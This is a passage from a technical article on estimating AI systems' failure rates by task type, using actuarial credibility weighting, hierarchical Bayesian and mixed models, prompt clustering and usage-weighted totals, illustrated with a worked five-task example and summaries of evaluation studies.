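The within-cell variance s² is the sum of the five products nᵢp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) divided by 2,065. The products are 3.984, 8.865, 7.840, 1.920 and 0, which add up to 22.609, so s² = 0.01095.

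The weighted squared distances of the cell rates from the overall rate of 1.11% add up to 0.1354. Chance alone would produce 4 × 0.01095 = 0.0438. Dividing the remaining 0.0916 by 1,334 gives a between-cell variance τ² of 0.0000687, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates between cells is 0.83 percentage points. K is 0.01095/0.0000687, or about 159 tests. The group mean is 1.44%.

| Task type | Failures / tests | Observed rate | Weight Z | Credibility estimate | Failures a day |
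|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4 / 1,000 | 0.40% | 0.86 | 0.54% | 21,700 |
| Information lookup | 9 / 600 | 1.50% | 0.79 | 1.49% | 44,600 |
| Coding | 8 / 400 | 2.00% | 0.72 | 1.84% | 27,600 |
| Health advice | 2 / 50 | 4.00% | 0.24 | 2.05% | 20,500 |
| Agentic tool tasks | 0 / 20 | 0.00% | 0.11 | 1.28% | 6,400 |
| Usage-weighted total | | 1.31% | | 1.21% | 121,000 |

The group mean is higher than the raw 1.11% because writing, which has 48% of the tests, has only 32% of the total credibility weight.

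The total falls from 131,000 failures a day to 121,000, mostly because the estimate for health advice halves, which removes about 19,500. The estimates for writing and agentic tasks rise by 5,700 and 6,400. The five estimates predict 23 failures across the 2,070 tests, the number observed, so the balance property holds for the tests. It doesn't hold for the deployment-wide total. An insurer's past exposure usually resembles the business it will price, but an evaluator's tests can have a very different mix of tasks from real use, so the changes from pooling that cancel out over the tests need not cancel out across the deployment.

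### Whether pooling predicts better

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a close relative of this method on language models. They drew small samples from multiple-choice benchmarks with dozens or hundreds of topics and estimated the accuracy of four small models on each topic. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times and treated accuracy on the full benchmark as the truth. Their estimator is a weighted average of a topic's sample accuracy and a regression prediction, which replaces the group mean. Its mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the sample accuracy alone and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. The gains came mostly from topics with 15 questions or fewer. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual ones, and most of them still contained the truth at least 90% of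 the time, though their nominal level was 95%.

Pooling was less accurate than plain averaging, however, on the BIG-bench text-generation tasks, where most topics had plenty of questions. The mean squared error was 0.0016 for the pooled estimates and 0.0010 for the plain averages. The comparison also drew its samples and its true values from the same benchmark, so it measures only how well pooling deals with small samples. The small models tested also failed far more often than a released model does on ordinary tasks.

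Their formula uses a separate variance for each topic. The agentic cell's variance would again be zero, so its clean record would get full weight and the estimate would be 0%. The Bühlmann–Straub method avoids this by using the average within-cell variance for every cell.

Medical statisticians pool in the same way when a drug trial reports results for subgroups of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials suggests that pooled estimates can predict better than the standard ones. Those trials typically have 10 to 30 subgroups, several times the number of cells in the five-task example.

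### Are agentic tasks like writing?

The agentic cell had no observed failures, so its estimate of 1.28% is 0.89 times the group mean. The evaluator has in effect assumed that agentic tasks fail about as often as the other four kinds.

This assumes that the cells are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known before testing suggests one is more likely to fail than another. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (Van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026) formalizes this for insurance by assuming that the unobserved risk characteristics of all groups are independent draws from the same distribution. The assumption may be reasonable for writing and information lookup. But agentic tasks have many steps, and the model can do damage at any of them, so most evaluators would expect a higher failure rate even before testing.

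Suppose an evaluator thinks that tasks of this kind fail about 5% of the time. Replacing the group mean with 5% and keeping the same weight gives an estimate of 4.4%, or 22,000 failures a day instead of 6,400. The tests are weak evidence for choosing between the two rates, because 20 passes are only about twice as likely at a true rate of 1.44% as at 5%.

Still, taking a record with no failures at face value would be worse. Van Rijn and colleagues describe the same problem in group life insurance, where between 0.01% and 1% of a working population dies each year. An insurer that sorts economic sectors into risk classes by their raw death rates will put many small sectors into the best class because nobody in them has died. A single death can then move a sector from the best class to the worst. Credibility weighting prevents this. It also improves on a failure estimate of zero for agentic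 tasks, provided the evaluator can justify the choice of group that supplies the average.

The objection also applies to pooling across products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that two systems built on the same underlying model can have very different failure profiles, depending on their guardrails, prompts and setting, and that an industry-wide average hides the difference. An evaluator who borrows agentic failure rates from another company's product assumes these details matter little.

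### Subgroups, and variances below zero

The simplest actuarial remedy is to pool only within subgroups of similar risks. In the five-task example, an evaluator might group coding, health advice and agentic tasks as demanding work, and put writing and lookup in a second group. The demanding group has 10 failures in 470 tests, a pooled rate of 2.13%.

Within this group, however, the formula for the between-cell variance gives −0.000118. Two of the three cells have only 50 and 20 tests, so chance alone would usually spread the rates further apart than the observed 2%, 4% and 0%. The estimator subtracts this expected chance variation from the observed variation, which gives a negative result even though a true variance cannot be negative.

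Dean says the method cannot be used in such a case. R Documentation's *Credibility Models* describes a standard program that instead sets negative values to zero when it calculates the weights. With τ² = 0, K is infinite, every cell gets Z = 0, and all three cells receive the group rate of 2.13%. The agentic estimate rises from 1.28% to 2.13%, or about 10,600 failures a day, while the usage-weighted total for all five cells moves only from 1.21% to 1.24%. A better formula won't remove the problem. *Parameter estimation in credibility theory* shows that one should not hope to find an estimator that always gives a valid answer within a large set of unbiased estimators.

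A zero here means the data are too thin to show a difference. It is poor evidence that coding, health advice and agentic tasks have the same true failure rate, and an evaluator who reports 2.13% for all three should say so.

Even a positive between-cell variance is shaky when it comes from five cells. If an evaluator could observe the true rates exactly, and they followed a normal distribution, an estimate of their variance from five cells would still have a standard error of 71% of the variance itself. With 50 cells it would be 20%. In the five-task example a single test result can change K considerably:

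| Health failures in 50 tests | K | Health estimate | Agentic estimate | Usage-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 1.37% | 1.15% | 1.11% |
| 2 (observed) | 159 | 2.05% | 1.28% | 1.21% |
| 3 | 91 | 3.25% | 1.42% | 1.35% |

An extra health failure raises the health estimate in two ways. It increases the observed rate, and it makes the cells look more different, which gives each cell's own record more weight. The choice of estimator matters less. *Credibility theory features of actuar*, by Dutang, Goulet and colleagues, also describes an iterative estimator, which gives K of about 136 for the observed data.

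Actuaries sometimes set K by judgement for this reason. An evaluator can instead estimate K from a larger collection of cells, such as the same task types across several earlier models, and apply it to the new model. This replaces a noisy estimate with an assumption that the new model's failure rates vary between tasks about as much as the earlier models' did.

### Hierarchies and regressions

Estimating strictly within subgroups ignores all evidence from cells outside each subgroup. *Hierarchical credibility*, which Jewell introduced in 1975, uses a small part of that evidence. It weights each cell's record against its subgroup's mean, and each subgroup's mean against the overall mean, with a separate credibility weight at each level.

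Dutang and colleagues analyse bodily-injury claims from car insurance in five US states. With all five states in one group, the between-state variance is 89,639, and the state with the fewest claims gets a weight of 0.73 on its own record. When they split the states into two groups, the variance between states within a group falls to 10,952, and that weight falls to 0.25. Most of the variation now lies between the groups, so the other states in a state's group are a much better guide to its claims.

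That result also shows how grouping can exaggerate similarity, because the two states in the first group happen to have the two highest claim averages of the five. If an evaluator groups cells by their observed failure rates, the cells within each group will look alike even if their true rates differ, and the formula will pool them too strongly. It is safer to fix the groups before looking at the results, using features such as whether the model can take actions. Van Rijn and colleagues use the data to choose the groups, but they apply credibility weights first and then cluster the weighted estimates. On data from a large European insurer, their groups were more stable from year to year than those from two versions of ordinary clustering.

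*Regression credibility* replaces the common mean with a prediction from known features. Hachemeister developed it in 1975 for claims that rise over time. He fitted a trend line for each state, then took a weighted average of that line and the collective one. For AI tests, the feature might be the number of steps in a task. The evaluator would predict a higher failure rate for agentic tasks because they are longer, then adjust that prediction using the cell's own results. Ohlsson does something similar for car models at a Swedish insurer, using a regression to predict the differences between them and credibility weighting to estimate what the regression misses. Fogliato and colleagues use a regression in the same way in their benchmark study. They found that it mostly captured how good each AI model was overall and little about the topics, so its predictions helped only where a model's accuracy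 was similar across topics.

In Hachemeister's version, the weighted line can fall outside the range between the two lines it is supposed to average, and an insurer that extends it into the future may get an absurd price. Bühlmann and Gisler's *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited* traces this fault to defining the line's intercept at time zero. It defines the intercept at the weighted average time of the observations instead, so that errors in level and slope no longer get mixed up. In the US data, this changes the next-quarter forecast for the state with the fewest claims from 1,507 to 1,597. An evaluator who uses task length in the regression should likewise centre it on the average length in the tests. Even then, if nearly all the tests are short, the estimate for long agentic tasks depends on a slope that the data barely determine. Five cells are too few for a regression, which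 would have to estimate a slope as well as a mean and a between-cell variance.

Researchers continue to build on these models. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) puts credibility weighting inside a neural network that prices car insurance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) develops a model for driverless cars that includes Bühlmann–Straub as a special case.

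### When squared error is the wrong loss

The formula Z = n/(n + K) minimises squared error, which penalises an estimate one point too low as much as one that is one point too high. Bühlmann thought this was not a sufficient reason to use the expected value as the estimate. He preferred an equilibrium argument, credited to Thyrion, that clients who share a claims record should, as a group, pay for their own claims. An evaluator can use the same argument for forecasts. If the model of the cells is right, the expected values for many cells with similar records add up to the right number of failures, which is what a forecast of the daily total needs.

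For a decision about whether to release a model, however, underestimating a harmful failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it. Suppose each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as a point of overestimation. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is then the 90th percentile of the posterior distribution instead of its mean. For agentic tasks, a beta prior with the same group mean and the same K puts that percentile at about 2.4%, nearly twice the credibility estimate. This figure depends on the same exchangeability assumption, so an evaluator who doubts that agentic tasks resemble the others should distrust it too.

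Pooling also causes problems for rules about single cells. Each credibility estimate has moved towards the mean, so the estimates are closer together than the true rates, and a list of cells above some limit will tend to be too short. Suppose a company refuses to release a model if any task type fails more than 3% of the time. Health advice breaks the rule at its observed rate of 4% but passes at its credibility estimate of 2.05%, although the same beta prior leaves about a 16% chance that the true rate is above 3%. The company would do better to base its rule on that probability and to run more health tests before deciding.

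## Hierarchical Bayesian models across tasks and models

*Hierarchical Bayesian models* produce a probability distribution for each cell's failure rate, whereas a credibility estimate is a single number. A company needs that distribution if it wants to block a release when any task type probably fails more than 3% of the time. A hierarchical model assumes that each cell has its own unknown failure rate, drawn from a common distribution whose parameters the evaluator must also estimate.

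### The beta-binomial model

In the simplest hierarchical model, each cell's failure rate p is a draw from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and the number of failures in *n* tests then follows the binomial model with that p. The mean and variance of the Beta distribution are

μ = α/(α + β) and τ² = μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1)

Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of *k* failures in *n* tests, which is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Adding the exponents gives the density of a Beta(α + k, β + n − k) distribution, so that is the posterior. With p̂ = k/n, its mean is

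(α + k)/(α + β + n) = [n/(n + α + β)] × p̂ + [(α + β)/(n + α + β)] × μ

This is the credibility formula with K = α + β, which equals Bühlmann's ratio of variances, s²/τ². A single test in a cell with rate p has variance p(1 − p). The average of p² over cells is μ² + τ², so the average within-cell variance is s² = μ(1 − μ) − τ². Substituting the expression for τ² gives s² = μ(1 − μ)(α + β)/(α + β + 1), which equals (α + β)τ².

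In the five-task example, K = 159 and the group mean of 1.44% give α = 2.3 and β = 157. Pooling therefore in effect adds 2.3 failures and 157 passes to each cell's results. Statisticians call the method *empirical Bayes* when they estimate α and β from the same tests and treat them as known.

| Agentic tool tasks | Mean | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 20 tests only (Jeffreys) | 2.4% | 0% to 11.7% | 15% |
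| Common distribution, Beta(2.3, 157) | 1.44% | 0.22% to 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Pooled posterior, Beta(2.3, 177) | 1.28% | 0.19% to 3.4% | 0.2% |

At half a million agentic tasks a day, pooling lowers the upper end of the interval from about 58,000 failures to about 17,000. Nearly all the extra precision comes from assuming that the agentic failure rate is drawn from the same distribution as the other four, since the 20 passes barely change that distribution. For the same reason, the standard error of the usage-weighted total falls from 0.34 to 0.21 percentage points.

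### The logistic mixed model

The beta-binomial model treats all cells alike, so it can't use the fact that two cells share a model or a task. The *logistic mixed model* can. It works with the log-odds of failure, ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value, so effects can be added without producing a rate below 0 or above 1. For model *m* on question *i* of task *t*,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = L + aₘ + bₜ + cₘₜ + dᵢ

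L is the average log-odds. The other terms are the effects of the model, the task, the particular combination of model and task, and the question. Each kind of effect follows a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation, which the evaluator estimates from the data. A smaller standard deviation pulls the estimated effects more strongly towards zero, so the amount of pooling can differ between kinds of effect.

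The question effect accounts for the dependence between repeated runs of one question, or between several models' answers to it. The idea is an old one from educational testing, where the Rasch model describes exam results by each student's ability and each question's difficulty. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the Rasch model is a logistic mixed model.

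Converting log-odds back into a failure rate requires averaging over the question effects, because setting them to zero can understate the rate users will encounter. Suppose a question of average difficulty, with a question effect of zero, has log-odds of −5, or a failure rate of 0.67%, and the question effects have a standard deviation of 2. The average failure rate over new questions is then about 3.2%, almost five times higher, because a few hard questions produce most of the failures.

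### A model that is safe overall and bad at one task

The term cₘₜ is the *interaction* between model and task. Suppose that the average cell fails 1% of the time, that one model has half the usual odds of failure, and that health advice doubles the odds for most models. Without an interaction, the formula predicts a 1% failure rate for this model on health advice. If the model actually fails 5% of the time there, its interaction must multiply the odds by 5.2 (1.65 on the log-odds scale), even though its overall effect still halves them.

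If nobody has tested this model on health advice, the best estimate of the interaction is zero, and the spread of interactions among other models and tasks indicates how far off that estimate could be. If the other effects are known, the 95% range for the failure rate is 0.7% to 1.5% when the interactions have a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.14% to 6.7% when the standard deviation is 1. An evaluator needs results from several models to estimate the spread, because with only one model, as in the five-task example, they can't separate the task effect from the interaction.

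Interactions are common in real results. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy and Smaug scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven questions, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction. A statistical model without interactions can't describe this, because it ranks the two language models the same way on every question.

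An interaction can also come from the answer format. Luo and colleagues found that the questions in a navigation task fell into two groups by whether the correct answer was "Yes" or "No", and that models differed in which group they did better on. Removing the estimated effect of such answer categories moved two models with nearly equal totals by hundreds of ranks in opposite directions. An evaluator who finds a large interaction on one task should read some of the failures before concluding that the model is bad at the task itself.

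In safety tests, the interaction may be between a prompt and a language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* separates how hard a prompt is to handle safely, how difficult a language is in general, and how much less safe that prompt becomes in that language. A simpler method, which gave each model configuration a single ability score, ranked the 61 configurations similarly (correlation 0.81) but could not separate these effects.

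For agents, performance also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bayesian logistic mixed model to 29,923 runs from nine agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 within a benchmark, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because the interaction between model and scaffold averages out only when more scaffolds are tested. An auditor who wants the failure rate of one product should therefore test the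 model in the scaffold that its users get.

Hardy and colleagues also checked their pooled model effects against four benchmarks that they had left out of the fit. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.79 for the pooled effects and 0.46 for plain average scores. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, so the intervals are wide. They found that scores were less reliable than rankings, and a deployment-wide failure rate depends on the scores.

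### Tests of the method on AI evaluations

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) presented software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, and recommended it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. The average over all questions is about 78% because most tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains' rates. This removes the influence of the number of questions in each domain, but it weights the domains equally, which may not match how people use Claude.

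The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each. The hierarchical model gave nearly the same differences as ordinary t-tests, as expected with so much data.

The third used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with four models, several levels of reasoning effort and about ten runs per task. On most tasks the models always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial version of the statistical model, which allows extra variation in success rates between tasks, described the data better than a binomial one, as measured by WAIC. WAIC estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial version for agents.

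These three examples are weak evidence for the claim about small samples. The GAIA example has few runs per task but 11,650 results in total, and none of them compares small-sample estimates with a known true rate.

Fogliato and colleagues had already made that comparison with their empirical Bayes estimator, which combines a topic's own average with a regression prediction. In one experiment they gave every topic the same number of questions. The table shows each method's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of the topic's own average, for the median data set.

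| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions per topic, the regression alone was much worse than the topic's own average, but the combined estimate still reduced the error by 14%. With 10 questions per topic, the gains were useful but modest.

Later work has used mixed models to represent individual questions as well as topic averages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, compared mixed models with simple averages on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Both methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, but the mixed model had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators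 can partly check.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. According to NIST's summary, the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about data tables and one about formal logic. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between runs of the same question on the logic task. Repeated runs would therefore improve an estimate more on the logic task, while the table task would benefit more from new questions.

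Estimates of question difficulty can reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was especially difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An evaluator who uses such labels as a regression feature should first check them against earlier models' results.

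### Clusters of similar prompts

All these models require related questions to be grouped, but safety prompts often come without useful labels, and many are slight variations on one attack. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026 workshop) describes a method that groups prompts by their text. It turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and clusters nearby prompts. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, with a uniform prior. Because the number of clusters is unknown, the method averages over many possible counts, giving more weight to those that fit the results better. The overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates.

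They tested it on four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, against two 2.8-billion-parameter language models. They sampled each combination of model and attack set 25 times and checked predictions on prompts left out of the fit. The mean absolute error was 4% to 73% lower than with methods that ignored clusters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

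The clusters clearly help predict results on similar prompts, but averaging over them may misstate the overall rate. It gives a cluster of one prompt as much weight as a cluster of fifty, regardless of how often attackers use each method. Some of the intervals also look too narrow for a forecast. On one attack set, the usual interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, while the cluster model's was 24% to 28%. The narrower interval reflects uncertainty about the attack types in that set, which the researchers had sampled many times, but not about types missing from it.

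### A prior for the spread between cells

The pooled intervals for the five-task example are also too narrow, because they treat α and β as known. The table shows the likelihood (the probability of the observed results) for four values of K, relative to its value at K = 159, with the group mean re-estimated for each K.

| K | Relative likelihood | Health estimate | Agentic estimate | Upper end of agentic 95% interval |
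|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 2.78% | 1.12% | 4.5% |
| 159 | 1.00 | 2.05% | 1.28% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 0.94 | 1.55% | 1.26% | 2.4% |
| Infinite (identical rates) | 0.21 | 1.11% | 1.11% | – |

K = 500 fits the data almost as well as K = 159, and the data don't rule out K = 50 or identical rates. A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the spread and averages over all its values, weighting each by its prior probability times its likelihood. Because the likelihood is so flat here, the prior strongly affects the answer.

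*Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012) summarises Andrew Gelman's advice to use a uniform prior on the standard deviation when there are at least five groups. With fewer than three groups, that prior gives no valid posterior. Five task types are therefore just enough, but splitting them into subgroups would leave fewer than five in each.

A popular alternative is the half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and has a long tail, so it allows both nearly identical and very different cells. Polson (2011) argues in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* that it should replace the older inverse-gamma default, which can badly distort results when most true effects are close to zero. *Minimaxity under the half-Cauchy prior* (2024) proves that the resulting estimates of normal means are minimax, meaning no other method has a lower worst-case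 expected squared error. The proof requires at least seven means, so it doesn't apply when there are only five cells.

When there are few groups, a prior with a long tail can give too much weight to implausibly large differences between them. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) recommends priors that put most of their probability on small to large differences and little on anything larger, such as the half-normal, which is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. The evaluator then has to choose the half-normal's scale. If the log-odds of failure have a standard deviation of 0.2 between cells, a cell one standard deviation above the mean has 1.5 times the odds of failure of a cell one standard deviation below it. With a standard deviation of 0.7 the ratio is 4, and with 2 it is 55.

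Luettgau and colleagues use half-normal priors with scales from 0.1 to 1. Their coding and reasoning example uses 0.1, which gives a 95% probability to standard deviations below 0.2. The data from thousands of questions easily outweighed that prior, and the estimates stayed far apart. A scale of 0.1 would be a poor choice for the five-task example, because 20 agentic tests could do little to outweigh the prior, and the observed odds of failure are ten times higher for health advice than for writing. A scale of 1 would allow a tenfold difference.

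The prior on the average rate matters too. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the same institute that stops testing once a hierarchical model's intervals are narrow enough. Its default prior for the average is centred on 50%, with about 95% of the probability between 5% and 95%. That is reasonable for many benchmarks, but an evaluator who expects failures in 1% of cases should move the centre, which the tool allows. In nine trials, the tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. A change of that size would matter most for rates below 1%, but none of the trials had a rate that low. For such rates, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop.

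### Checking the model

A *posterior predictive check* simulates new test results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. Suppose an evaluator assumed that all five task types fail at the overall rate of 1.11%. Simulated sets of 1,000 writing tests would then average about 11 failures, and only 1.4% of the sets would have four or fewer. The real tests had four failures, which is good reason to doubt the assumption.

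A posterior predictive check has to test the feature that matters, because a binomial model can reproduce the average success rate on agentic tasks and still be badly wrong about individual tasks. If the model assumes a 50% success rate on every task, it predicts that five runs will all pass or all fail on about 6% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues found such uniform results on about 80% of programming problems. Luettgau and colleagues list posterior predictive checks as part of their method but rely on WAIC in their examples.

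These checks reuse the data the model was fitted to, so they can miss errors in its predictions for new tasks. In a *leave-one-task-out test*, the evaluator removes a whole task, refits the model to the others, and predicts the missing results. When health advice is removed, the other four cells give K = 210 and a group mean of 1.19%. The refitted model predicts 0.6 failures in 50 health-advice tests, with a 13% probability of two or more, so the two observed failures are not unusual.

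The result for writing is very different. The other four cells differ so little that the estimated between-cell variance is negative. Setting it to zero gives a common rate of 1.78%, or about 18 expected failures in 1,000 tests. At that rate, the chance of four or fewer failures is about 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator had instead used K = 159 from earlier models, the chance would have been 5%. This failed prediction is a good reason to use a prior that allows some variation between cells.

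Leave-one-task-out tests are harder than the more common kind, which leaves out one result at a time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared people working with a language model and people working with only the internet on five tasks. The researchers tried independent and partially pooled models and chose a pooled one by leaving out single results. This is a sensible way to choose a model for those five tasks, but it gives little evidence about how well the model would predict results on a sixth, because every prediction could draw on other people's results on the same task.

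No such test helps much with the agentic cell, because 20 passes would be unsurprising at a true rate of either 1.4% or 5%.

### Does pooling hide the worst cell?

The main objection to pooling is that evaluators care most about the task where a model is dangerous, and pooling pulls that task's estimated failure rate toward those of the other tasks. In the five-task example, pooling halves the estimate for health advice.

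The guarantees behind pooled estimates don't fully resolve the objection. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average across all topics, so they can miss it much more often for a few unusual ones. They also caution against minimizing average error over all topics when only some of them are of interest.

A simulation of drug trials in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* shows that pooling can either increase or reduce error. In one scenario, the drug did not work in a particular subgroup. Pooling made it look slightly effective there and raised the typical error in that subgroup from 0.20 to 0.22. But researchers don't know in advance which subgroup is worst, and usually pick the one with the worst estimate. The worst of several noisy estimates is usually partly due to bad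 luck, which pooling corrects for. The subgroup picked this way was the right one in 51% of simulations without pooling and 63% with it. For the subgroup picked, pooling reduced the typical error from 0.40 to 0.27 and raised the coverage of the 95% intervals from 81% to 91%.

Pooling can still go wrong when it treats all differences alike. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) studied school assessments, where the US national programme withholds results for groups of fewer than 62 students. A standard hierarchical model gave narrow intervals that often missed the true values. When the model estimated a separate between-area variance for each regression coefficient, its intervals contained the true values about as often as stated. An evaluator can get similar flexibility from the logistic mixed model by giving model, task and interaction effects separate variances.

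Heavier tails are another remedy. A normal distribution of true rates pulls every cell's estimate towards the mean by a fixed fraction of its distance. With a weight of one half, an estimate six standard errors from the mean moves by three. A Cauchy distribution with a comparable scale would move it by only about a third of a standard error, because extreme rates are plausible under it. In the drug simulation, a heavy-tailed prior called the regularised horseshoe found the worst subgroup 65% of the time. Heavy tails can't help a cell with few tests, though. A cell with the average failure rate of 1.44% would have two or more failures in 50 tests 16% of the time, so the health result is hardly extreme.

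Evaluators can also add *covariates*, the known features that regression credibility uses. To use a covariate for whether the model can take actions, they need several agentic cells, perhaps from other models, because they can't tell from a single cell whether a high failure rate comes from tool use or from that particular task.

Keeping unlike tasks in separate groups avoids the problem more directly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool related subjects within a domain but treat domains such as coding and law as independent, reasoning that they rely on different skills. But each group then has fewer cells from which to estimate the spread.

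Evaluators can report raw and pooled results together, whichever model they choose. In this table, the raw results use the Jeffreys interval, and the pooled results treat α and β as known.

| Task type | Raw rate (95% interval) | Pooled rate (95% interval) | Chance above 3%, raw | Chance above 3%, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.40% (0.14–0.95%) | 0.54% (0.21–1.04%) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
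| Information lookup | 1.50% (0.74–2.72%) | 1.49% (0.75–2.46%) | 1% | 0.3% |
| Coding | 2.00% (0.95–3.74%) | 1.84% (0.90–3.11%) | 12% | 3% |
| Health advice | 4.00% (0.8–12.2%) | 2.05% (0.60–4.36%) | 70% | 16% |
| Agentic tool tasks | 0.00% (0–11.7%) | 1.28% (0.19–3.36%) | 27% | 4% |

Pooling makes little difference to the results for writing and lookup. For health advice, it lowers the estimated chance that the failure rate exceeds a 3% limit from 70% to 16%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much depended on the assumption that health advice resembles the other tasks. More health tests would remove most of the difference between the raw and pooled results. If the model failed 20 of 500 health tests, the raw rate would still be 4%, but the same prior would give a pooled rate of 3.4%.

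## Weighting the estimates by how the system is used

The totals so far were calculated as if the usage shares in the five-task example were known. An evaluator usually has to estimate these shares too, often from data about another product, and then match them to tests sorted into different categories.

### The operational profile and poststratification

Reliability engineers call the usage mix the operational profile, and John Musa gave the standard account of it in a 1993 article, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. Testers who follow the profile choose test cases in proportion to use, so the raw failure rate in testing already estimates the rate in the field. In the five-task example, 2,070 tests chosen this way would include 207 on health advice instead of 50, and about 104 on agentic tasks instead of 20. If the cells failed at their tested rates, the standard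 error of the total would be 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.34.

AI evaluators often work with tests that already exist, so they have to correct for the mix of tests afterwards. Survey statisticians call this *poststratification*. A pollster whose sample has too few young people averages the answers within each age group, then weights the groups by their shares in the census. The usage-weighted rate is calculated the same way, with each category of test weighted by its share of usage. Each health test counts 4.1 times as much as it does in the raw score, and each writing test 0.83 times as much.

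Poststratification corrects only the proportions between groups. An evaluator who uses it still has to assume that the health tests resemble the health questions users ask, just as a pollster assumes that the young people who answered resemble those who didn't. The evaluator also has to find a source for each group's share of use, whereas a pollster can take the shares from a census.

### What the usage data cover

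The newest public shares for ChatGPT come from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a data set released on October 26. A language model sorted a million messages a month into 23 labels, which the data set groups into seven topics. The shares in this table come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), except the last row, which is the remainder.

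| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (code, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |

About a fifth of all messages seek information, roughly the same share as writing, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*.

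With a million messages, the random error in the 4.6% share is only about 0.02 percentage points. The sample's omissions matter far more. It excludes messages from business accounts, from users under 18, from people who deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data, and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. Some of the fall in technical help may be due to programmers moving to Codex.

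The usage shares also change when the method changes. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, notes that the third version restated earlier months. In the new series, non-work use is 48.4% for July 2024, whereas OpenAI's 2025 study reported 53% for June 2024. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy and withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages, so the rarest uses are missing.

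The 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* is still useful because it classifies messages by purpose. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes the study's sample as 1.58 million messages drawn at random from more than 1.1 million conversations. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to do something, and 11% expressed a view or feeling.

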